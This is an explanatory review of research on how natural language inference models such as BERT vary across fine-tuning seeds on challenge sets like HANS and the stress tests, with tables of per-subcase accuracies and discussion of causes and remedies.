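# How accuracy on natural language inference challenge sets varies across fine-tuning seeds

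## The task, the test sets and what a random seed changes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT on this task 100 times with the same data, changing only the random seed. The 100 copies scored within 1.2 percentage points of one another on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one group of items in a test set that targets known shortcuts.

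Researchers usually test one trained copy of a model, or a handful. A researcher who had trained only one of those hundred copies could have published a challenge-set accuracy near either end of the range, and could not have known this from the ordinary test score.

### Natural language inference and MultiNLI

An NLI item consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is *entailment* if the truth of the premise guarantees the hypothesis, *contradiction* if it rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if it leaves the matter open. These examples come from MultiNLI, the dataset behind most of the experiments on seeds and challenge sets:

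| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The last pair is neutral because someone who lives in Carrollton may rent a flat there.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. A crowdworker wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. The development set, which researchers hold back for testing, has 2,000 pairs from each of the ten. Its *matched* half covers the five training genres and its *mismatched*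 half covers the other five. Four more workers labelled each development pair, and the majority label counts as correct. Individual workers agreed with that label 88.7% of the time, which is a rough guide to how much a model at 84% could still improve.

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. For models trained on MultiNLI, researchers usually measure it on the matched development set (9,815 pairs after removing those without a majority label), because the official test labels are not public. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source. MultiNLI's mismatched development set differs from the training data in genre, but the same crowdworkers wrote it under nearly the same instructions, and BERT scores only about a point lower on it than on the matched set. Accuracy drops much more on challenge sets, which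 researchers build to test whether a model relies on a particular shortcut or lacks a particular skill.

### Fine-tuning and its seed

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. In pretraining, they hid 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, and the network learned to predict them. It also learned to tell whether one passage had followed another in the original. Neither task needs human labels. In fine-tuning, training continues from the pretrained weights on labelled examples of one task.

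For NLI, premise and hypothesis enter the network as a single sequence with a special marker in front. In BERT-base, the smaller version with 110 million weights, the network turns that marker into a vector *C* of 768 numbers. A new classifier layer *W*, with one row of 768 weights for each label, converts the vector into three probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{T})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Each update adjusts all the weights, both pretrained and newly added, to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 and three passes through the data, or roughly 36,800 updates on MultiNLI.

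The fine-tuning seed fixes two random choices in this procedure:

- **The starting weights of the classifier layer.** Its 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights have no pretrained values, so the program draws them at random, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.
- **The order of the training examples.** The program shuffles them, which determines what each batch contains and when it comes.

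Everything else stays the same, including the pretrained weights, training pairs, learning rate and number of passes. Two runs with different seeds therefore differ in about 0.002% of their weights at the start. They diverge because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

Devlin and colleagues found that the larger version of BERT sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they trained it several times with different seeds and kept the run with the best development score. Choosing a run this way does not help when all the runs score alike on development data but differ on other data.

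In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used separate seeds for the initial classifier weights and the order of training examples, and ran every combination, for a total of 2,100 runs over four datasets. On RTE, a small inference dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across all runs. Fixing the initial weights reduced it only to 6.6 points on average, and fixing the example order only to 6.7. The two sources therefore contribute about equally, but most of the spread must depend on how a particular initialization and a particular order combine. These were in-distribution scores, and some runs on the three small datasets failed to learn at all. On the largest dataset, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points. MultiNLI is almost six times larger than that, so its stable development scores are unsurprising.

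### How HANS works

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set built around three shortcuts that a model might learn from MultiNLI. A model using the lexical-overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it does so whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, and under the constituent heuristic, whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

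| Heuristic | Item where it gives the right answer | Item where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
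| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

In the lexical-overlap item on the right, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but swaps the visitor and the host, and one visit does not imply a return visit. In the subsequence item, the words "the lawyer danced" appear consecutively in the premise, but it was the senator who danced. In the last item, "the actor slept" is a whole clause of the premise, but because of the word "if", it may or may not be true.

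There was good reason to expect models to learn these rules. In the MultiNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the heuristic. The counts also help explain the puzzle of the 100 runs. Contradicting pairs make up 0.07% of the training data, and at that rate the matched development set would hold six or seven of them. Getting all of them wrong instead of right would lower a model's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

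HANS makes such cases common. For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it fails, thirty subcases in all, and generated 1,000 items from each. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" with the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. The 30,000 items fall into six groups of 5,000, an entailed and a non-entailed group for each heuristic. The researchers chose nouns that make plausible subjects and objects for the verbs, so that a model cannot solve an item by detecting an absurd hypothesis. They also kept the groups from overlapping. For example, the hypothesis in a lexical-overlap item is never an unbroken string from the premise.

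HANS has two labels where MultiNLI has three. The premise "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge but does not rule it out, so annotators could defend labeling "The actor helped the judge" as either "contradiction" or "neutral". McCoy and colleagues therefore merged the two into "non-entailment". The model still chooses among three labels, and the scoring program counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

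With two labels, random guessing gets 50% on every group. A model that follows the heuristics always answers "entailment", so it scores near 100% on the entailed half and near 0% on the non-entailed half. A score near zero therefore shows that the model is consistently applying the wrong rule, not guessing. The average over both halves is still 50%, so the overall HANS score can mislead. It also hides differences between runs, because the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset is a sixth of HANS and a 50-point change there moves the overall score by only about 8 points.

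### The original HANS result

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI and tested it alongside three older models. BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. Its accuracy on HANS was:

| Correct label | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-entailment | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The older models did even worse on most of the non-entailed items, and none exceeded 11% accuracy on any of the three groups. BERT correctly classified 39% of the lexical-overlap items in which "and" joins two nouns, but none of the items that swap subject and object.

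People can solve most of the items. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed half and 77% on the non-entailed half, and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT also has the capacity to solve them. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, it reached 100% in all six groups, though that test used the same templates as the added examples. The most likely explanation is that MultiNLI alone provides too little training signal against the shortcuts.

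The paper gives one score per model and does not measure how much another seed would have changed it. Later work repeated this experiment over many seeds. The weakness also appears in models newer than BERT. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen, two families of generative language models, on a small part of MultiNLI. Before any corrective method was applied, they got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS items right, which is far above BERT's 2019 figures but below the 50% expected from random guessing.

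### The stress tests

The other main group of challenge sets is older. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, sorted the mistakes of a leading model of the time by apparent cause and built six tests around the common ones:

| Test | Construction |
|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replace a word in a sentence with its opposite ("I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story") |
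| Numerical reasoning | Change or qualify a number from an algebra problem |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise |
| Spelling | Misspell one word of the hypothesis |

The antonymy and numerical reasoning tests each test a skill. The other four alter existing MultiNLI pairs in ways that should leave the label unchanged. The word-overlap test works in the opposite direction from HANS by adding words to the hypothesis that the premise lacks, so a model that depends on overlap tends to change its prediction from "entailment" to "neutral".

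The numerical test has 7,596 items. One premise is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". To make an entailed hypothesis, the program changes one of the numbers and puts "less than" or "more than" in front, whichever makes the hypothesis true; here 350 becomes "less than 750". To make a contradiction, it either changes the number without adding a qualifier or keeps the number and adds one. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) has an example of the second kind, in which Adam's adolescence lasts 1/6 of his lifetime in the premise and less than 1/6 in the hypothesis. To make a neutral item, the program swaps the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair: if Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

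All three kinds of item repeat nearly every word of the premise, so a model that relies on overlap answers "entailment" each time and gets about a third right, which is also the chance level because the stress tests keep all three labels. The six models that Naik and colleagues tested, all older than BERT, scored between 21% and 31%. On the items that both their best and their worst model missed, 78.3% of the errors were false "entailment" answers. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base with ten seeds, and its accuracy varied more on the numerical test than on any other stress test.

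### Mean, standard deviation and range

Three numbers describe how a score varies over *n* runs with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The mean *ā* is their average. The range is the distance from the lowest to the highest. The seed standard deviation measures how far runs typically fall from the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar{a})^2}$$

Three runs with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% have a mean of 30%, a range of 20 points and a standard deviation of 10 points. Some software divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, which would give 8.2 points here but makes almost no difference with 100 runs. The range never shrinks as runs are added, so a range from ten runs is not comparable with one from a hundred.

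Even a few runs can show a wide spread. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary BERT fine-tuning with three seeds averaged 9.5% accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of the three scores must differ by at least about 17 points.

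## One hundred BERT models tested on HANS

The first HANS results for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy and colleagues then tested 100 models in a study released in November 2019 and published at the BlackboxNLP workshop a year later. They fine-tuned each model from the same pretrained weights, the public BERT-base uncased release, for three epochs on MultiNLI, changing only the fine-tuning seed.

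The researchers tested every run on HANS and on the matched development set of MultiNLI, which they did not use to choose settings or discard runs.

### Agreement on MultiNLI

The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, a gap of about 118 items out of 9,815. Models with equal scores can make different mistakes, so McCoy and colleagues also compared the answers item by item. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. Two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would agree on at most 73%.

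| MultiNLI development items | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs right | 6,526 | 66% |
| Some runs right, some wrong | 2,763 | 28% |
| All 100 runs wrong | 526 | 5% |

Some of the 526 items have doubtful labels. In one, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The official label is "entailment", although the premise mentions no report. Other items require world knowledge, such as that nodding is different from shaking one's head. In another item, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows a second, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. The correct label is "contradiction", and all 100 runs missed it. McCoy and colleagues take such failures as further evidence that the models rely on lexical overlap.

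### Results for the six groups of HANS items

The 100 runs scored as follows:

| Group | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Constituent, entailed | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
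| Constituent, non-entailed | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Most of the variation is in the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. This spread is too large to come from the limited number of test items. If every run had the same 28% chance of getting each of the 5,000 items right, independently of the other items, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points.

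The 16% accuracy in the original HANS paper is one standard deviation below the mean of the later 100 runs. That paper's single run got every item that swaps subject and object wrong, but the 100 runs averaged 19% on those items, and the best run reached 66%.

### Which constructions vary

These are the results for the fifteen non-entailed subcases:

| Heuristic | Item (the correct answer is "non-entailment") | Min. | Max. | Mean | SD |
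|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | *Subject-object swap:* The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| | *Prepositional phrase:* The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| | *Relative clause:* The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
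| | *Conjunction:* The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| | *Passive:* The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence | *Clause as object:* The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| | *Prepositional phrase on subject:* The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
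| | *Relative clause on subject:* The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 0% | 23% | 7% | 4 |
| | *Shortened relative clause:* The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| | *Verb without object:* Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 2% | 13% | 6% | 2 |
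| Constituent | *Conditional clause:* Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| | *Main clause beside a condition:* Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| | *Clause under a verb:* The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 2% | 42% | 17% | 8 |
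| | *Disjunction:* The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| | *Adverb:* Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 0% | 17% | 6% | 4 |

In five of these subcases, including passives, even the best of the 100 runs got no more than 5% right. The runs got at least 99% of passives right when the correct label was "entailment", so they gave that answer to almost every passive item. Accuracy on passives therefore varied little between runs.

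Five other subcases have ranges of more than 50 points. Four belong to the lexical-overlap group, and the fifth, the conditional clause, belongs to the constituent group. McCoy and colleagues describe performance on the constituent group as reasonably consistent, but that is true only of its average, which stays low and steady partly because no run could solve two of the subcases. BERT's accuracy on sentences with "if" and "unless" varies almost as much across runs as its accuracy on sentences that test word order.

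The published standard deviations imply that accuracies on the variable lexical-overlap subcases also rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the average over the five subcases would be about 6 points if their accuracies varied independently from run to run, and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The observed value is 12, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.8. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how strongly they rely on lexical overlap in general, and less in how well they handle particular constructions.

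Accuracy varied much less on the entailed half of HANS. In thirteen of its fifteen subcases, every run got at least 93% right. The largest exception is the conjunction subcase, where accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% on items such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which entails "The secretaries saw the actors". These errors suggest that some runs are less likely to answer "entailment" when "and" joins two nouns. This bias would also raise their scores on the non-entailed conjunction items, even if they processed the grammar no better.

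### The many-minima explanation

McCoy and colleagues attribute the spread to the shape of the loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of all the model's weights. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface toward a local minimum, a point where any small change would raise the loss. A large network has many local minima, and some may fit MultiNLI equally well but correspond to models that treat word order differently. In that case, the training loss doesn't distinguish between them, and small differences in starting weights and example order determine which one a run reaches.

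A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit both. A model with a strong bias toward grammatical rules would learn the same rules in every run. The researchers contrast BERT with children, who learn much the same grammar even though they each hear very different sentences.

"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" proposes two remedies: models with stronger inductive biases, and training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena. With broader training sets, fewer minima would correspond to models that ignore any of those phenomena.

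The researchers inferred this explanation from the scores and did not examine the loss surface. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) later examined it for models trained on MultiNLI.

### Earlier studies on synthetic tasks

Several groups had already seen large differences between seeds in small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. These groups used artificial tasks, where a researcher can leave out the training examples that would distinguish between two rules.

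Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. The task was to replace each input symbol with three symbols from an output alphabet belonging to it. Training inputs had five to ten symbols and no repeats. A network that had learned the rule would have no trouble with other lengths or with repeated symbols, but many did:

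| Test inputs | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 99.73% | 99.88% | 99.85% | 0.03 |
| With repeated symbols | 45.70% | 99.85% | 86.67% | 13.39 |
| One to four symbols | 32.80% | 96.35% | 64.36% | 18.61 |
| Eleven to fifteen symbols | 0.15% | 97.60% | 32.09% | 20.63 |

The network with the best score on long inputs had the worst score on repeated symbols, and across all 50 networks the two scores had a correlation of −0.71. Networks that did better on one of these unfamiliar kinds of input tended to do worse on the other, which was not the case for the lexical-overlap subcases of HANS.

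McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn English statements into questions. From a sentence like "My walrus can giggle", a network could learn to front either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", fronting the main verb's auxiliary correctly gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while fronting the first auxiliary gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" The training data contained no questions of this kind. The researchers trained six network designs on two versions of the language, with 100 random initializations for each combination, for a total of 1,200 networks.

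Five of the six designs reproduced more than 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly. Accuracy on the withheld questions often varied widely with the initialization. Most networks of one design produced the wrong auxiliary, but one was almost always right. Only one design had a strong bias toward the correct rule. All six produced the correct auxiliary more often when the language included agreement between subject and verb, which is additional evidence of sentence structure. The choice of network and the content of the training data both made a difference, so the experiment offers some support for both of the remedies later proposed for BERT.

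Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 networks to apply two lookup tables in succession to strings of three bits. Average accuracy on withheld inputs was 19.6%, but about 2% of the networks exceeded 80%. The researchers then retrained 1,000 times from one of the most successful initializations and 1,000 times from one of the least successful. The two sets of results looked alike, so the researchers attributed success to the random order of training tasks rather than to the starting weights. The 100 BERT runs cannot separate the effects of these two factors on HANS accuracy, because both the classifier's starting weights and the example order changed in every run.

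### Counterexamples in MultiNLI

Nobody designed MultiNLI to leave the choice between rules open, but examples that could decide it are as rare for the other two heuristics as for lexical overlap. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs for all three:

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
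| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

One contradicting pair has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." Removing the pairs that a rule about negation could explain leaves 128 of the 261.

The 261 pairs affect the training loss as little as they affect the development score. Raising the probability that a model gives the correct label from 0.1 to 0.9 on all 261 pairs would lower its average loss over the training set by about 0.0015, while a model that guesses among the three labels has a loss of 1.1. Two runs can therefore differ completely on these pairs and still have almost the same training loss.

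The counts overlap, because every constituent pair is also a subsequence pair and every subsequence pair is also a lexical-overlap pair. HANS keeps its groups separate, so subtracting the narrower counts from the broader ones gives a fairer comparison:

| Pairs that fit | Supporting | Contradicting | Mean on non-entailed HANS group | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap only | 884 | 189 | 28% | 12 |
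| Subsequence but not constituent | 270 | 14 | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 13% | 4 |

Groups with more contradicting pairs have a higher mean accuracy and a larger spread. This suggests that seeds matter most when the training data contain some evidence against a shortcut but not enough to rule it out. With only 14 contradicting pairs, nearly every run follows the shortcut. However, three groups are too few to establish a rule, and the constructions also differ in difficulty.

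*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such rare pairs account for BERT's limited success on HANS. The team counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, and assigned 85% of them to the lexical-overlap type. The HANS paper counted only 261, probably because the two teams matched words differently, but even 727 pairs make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

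They then ranked all non-entailed training pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. As they removed more pairs from the top of the list, accuracy on HANS fell steadily. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not lower accuracy as much. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from a few counterexamples but does not enable it to handle patterns missing from the training data.

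### Longer training

Tu and colleagues also found that BERT learns the rare pairs late. Accuracy on MultiNLI levels off after about three passes through the data, which is where the 100 runs stopped. Accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth pass, and the training loss on non-entailed pairs with high overlap takes more than fifteen passes to approach zero.

The loss on the decisive examples is still falling after three passes, which complicates the many-minima account because the 100 runs may not have reached minima. Some of the spread could come from stopping them at different stages of the same learning process.

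If that fully explained the spread, longer training should reduce it. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 passes with each of five seeds and kept the version of each run with the best MultiNLI score. On entailed and non-entailed lexical-overlap items together, these runs averaged 75.8%, compared with about 62% for the 100 shorter runs. Their standard deviation was 4.9 points, compared with about 6 for the 100 runs, whose accuracy hardly varies on half of those items. Longer training raised the average considerably, but the five runs do not show a clear reduction in the spread.

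### Adding counterexamples

The authors' second remedy, better training data, has a direct test. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used the 100 runs as their baseline and added a small number of counterexamples to MultiNLI. They took a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", exchanged its subject and object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. They trained 15 runs with each of three quantities of added pairs. Average accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items was:

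| Added pairs | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause | Conjunction | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 100 runs) | 19% | 41% | 33% | 45% | 1% |
| 101 | 53% | 61% | 53% | 59% | 4% |
| 405 | 100% | 81% | 77% | 69% | 29% |
| 1,215 | 100% | 89% | 83% | 81% | 13% |

Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, the runs averaged 100% on subject-object swap. Because that average is rounded and covers 15 runs, no run can have scored below about 92%. So the range on this subcase shrank from 66 points to at most 8, as the authors' account predicts.

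The improvement on relative clauses and prepositional phrases is more informative, because the added pairs were chosen only for their swapped subjects and objects. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much of the necessary grammar in pretraining, but that training on MultiNLI did too little to make the model use it. Passives are an exception and may require knowledge that pretraining did not provide.

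The added pairs also made the models less likely to answer "entailment" where it was correct. With the two larger sets, accuracy on the *entailed* lexical-overlap items fell from 96% to 77%. Accuracy on the non-entailed items improved much less for the other two heuristics. With 1,215 added pairs, it rose from 5% to 23% on the subsequence items and from 13% to 18% on the constituent items.

### Limits of the design

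All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they show only how much fine-tuning results vary from that starting point. Another pretrained copy of BERT might have a different average or spread. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would increase the variation, and later researchers tested this.

The runs also share one architecture and size. Tu and colleagues tested BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights as BERT-base, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT and about ten times as much pretraining text. Each figure is an average over five seeds:

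| Model | MultiNLI | All of HANS | Standard deviation on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 3.4 |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 0.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 1.6 |

The stronger models did better on HANS and varied less. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and an overall HANS score can hide large differences within one group.

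The spread also depends on the task. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing, then tested it on pairs with the same words in a different order. Its accuracy averaged 36.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points over five seeds. These runs failed consistently, much as the 100 runs did on passives.

The results are also limited to models fine-tuned with the three-pass recipe. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) tracked five sizes of BERT during fine-tuning and found that reliance on overlap declined gradually in all of them, and more in the larger ones. Researchers have still kept the original recipe so that their results remain comparable. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used it for BERT-base, but noted that training for more than ten passes significantly improved HANS accuracy in every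 setting.

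## Ten seeds, eight models and fifteen test sets

The 100 runs all used BERT-base and HANS, so they could not show whether other models or challenge sets had a similar spread. At about the same time, Zhou and colleagues at the University of North Carolina trained eight models with ten seeds each and tested every run on three standard sets and twelve challenge sets. Scores on most of the challenge sets were fairly steady across seeds. The main exceptions were HANS and two sets of generated items about numbers, where the scores of every BERT-like model in the study varied far more than on MultiNLI.

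### Models and test sets

Two of the eight models are versions of ESIM, a recurrent network that predates BERT. One uses word representations from ELMo, an early pretrained language model. The other six are BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in base and large sizes. XLNet resembles BERT but is pretrained to predict words one after another.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on MultiNLI combined with SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are image captions. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 500 updates. Each run produced 117 checkpoints over roughly two passes through the combined data.

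Six of the twelve challenge sets are the stress tests. The other six are HANS and the following:

- SNLI-hard keeps the SNLI test items that a model cannot solve by looking at only one of the two sentences.
- Break-NLI swaps words in a premise, so that the label depends on knowing how the old and new words relate.
- SICK pairs sentences derived from descriptions of images and videos.
- Natural EQUATE has 1,384 pairs involving quantities, taken from news articles, Reddit headlines and older inference data.
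- Synthetic EQUATE has 8,318 generated pairs involving quantities.

The last two come from *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), whose synthetic half adds 722 arithmetic items to the numerical stress test. In one arithmetic item, a farmer has 6,048 lambs, each black or white, 193 of them white, and the hypothesis is that 5,855 are black. The other 7,596 items, 91% of the synthetic half, are the stress test itself, so the similar results on these two sets count as one finding.

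The table gives BERT-base's results, from the steadiest sets to the least steady, and adds the size-adjusted deviation of RoBERTa-large for comparison.

| Test set | Items | BERT-base mean | Standard deviation | Size-adjusted, BERT-base | Size-adjusted, RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9,842 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 9,832 | 84.9% | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
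| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 81.3% | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 9,815 | 84.7% | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural EQUATE | 1,384 | 60.3% | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Spelling | 8,243 | 76.9% | 0.28 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Length mismatch | 9,815 | 81.8% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Break-NLI | 8,193 | 95.5% | 0.38 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Antonymy | 1,561 | 65.0% | 0.89 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| SICK | 9,841 | 57.2% | 0.34 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
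| Negation | 9,815 | 55.4% | 0.65 | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| Word overlap | 9,815 | 59.6% | 0.90 | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 62.3% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| Synthetic EQUATE | 8,318 | 39.4% | 3.29 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 39.0% | 3.76 | 13.7 | 27.4 |

Low accuracy alone does not make a test set unstable. BERT-base scores lower on SICK than on HANS, but its SICK scores hardly change from seed to seed.

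### Adjusting for the size of a test set

A small test set gives noisier scores than a large one, so raw standard deviations are not directly comparable. If a model's answers to different items vary independently, the standard deviation of its accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply by that square root and express the result relative to the matched MultiNLI set:

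$$D = \frac{s_{\text{test}}}{s_{\text{MNLI}}}\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{test}}}{N_{\text{MNLI}}}}$$

Here *s* is the seed standard deviation and *N* is the number of items. The largest *s* in the study is 5.25 points, for RoBERTa-large on the numerical test, which is about 31 times the model's 0.17 on MultiNLI. Adjusting for the slightly smaller size of the numerical test lowers the ratio to about 27. This is a ratio of standard deviations, although the paper's introduction calls it a ratio of variances, which would be about 750.

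The adjustment assumes that answers are independent, but the unstable sets are the ones that violate this assumption. HANS has three times as many items as MultiNLI, so the formula raises its ratio from 6 to 11, even though the extra items may do little to stabilize the score.

The ratios are also imprecise, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter of the true value. XLNet-base has a larger raw deviation on the numerical test than BERT-base (4.31 against 3.76 points) but a slightly smaller ratio, because its MultiNLI scores also varied more.

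The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes. In the five-seed experiment by Tu and colleagues, BERT-large's accuracy on HANS varied much less across seeds than BERT-base's. With ten seeds, Zhou and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.8 points for the large model and 1.5 for the base model. The averages in the two studies agree to within about a point. Five runs seem to have been enough to estimate the averages but not the standard deviations.

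Zhou and colleagues conclude that the instability does not depend on the choice of model. That holds for the six BERT-like models, whose size-adjusted deviations ranged from 6.6 to 18.5 on HANS and from 13.3 to 27.4 on the numerical test, but not for plain ESIM, which averaged 49.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS, so ESIM probably learned only the shortcuts in every run, which would explain why its scores were stable.

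### Swings within a single run

The instability appears well before the end of training. Accuracy on MultiNLI and SNLI changes smoothly, while accuracy on HANS and the numerical test jumps up and down. On the numerical test, accuracy can differ greatly between neighboring checkpoints of the same run, which are only 500 updates apart. Zhou and colleagues think this contributes to the spread in final scores, because training may stop at a high or a low point.

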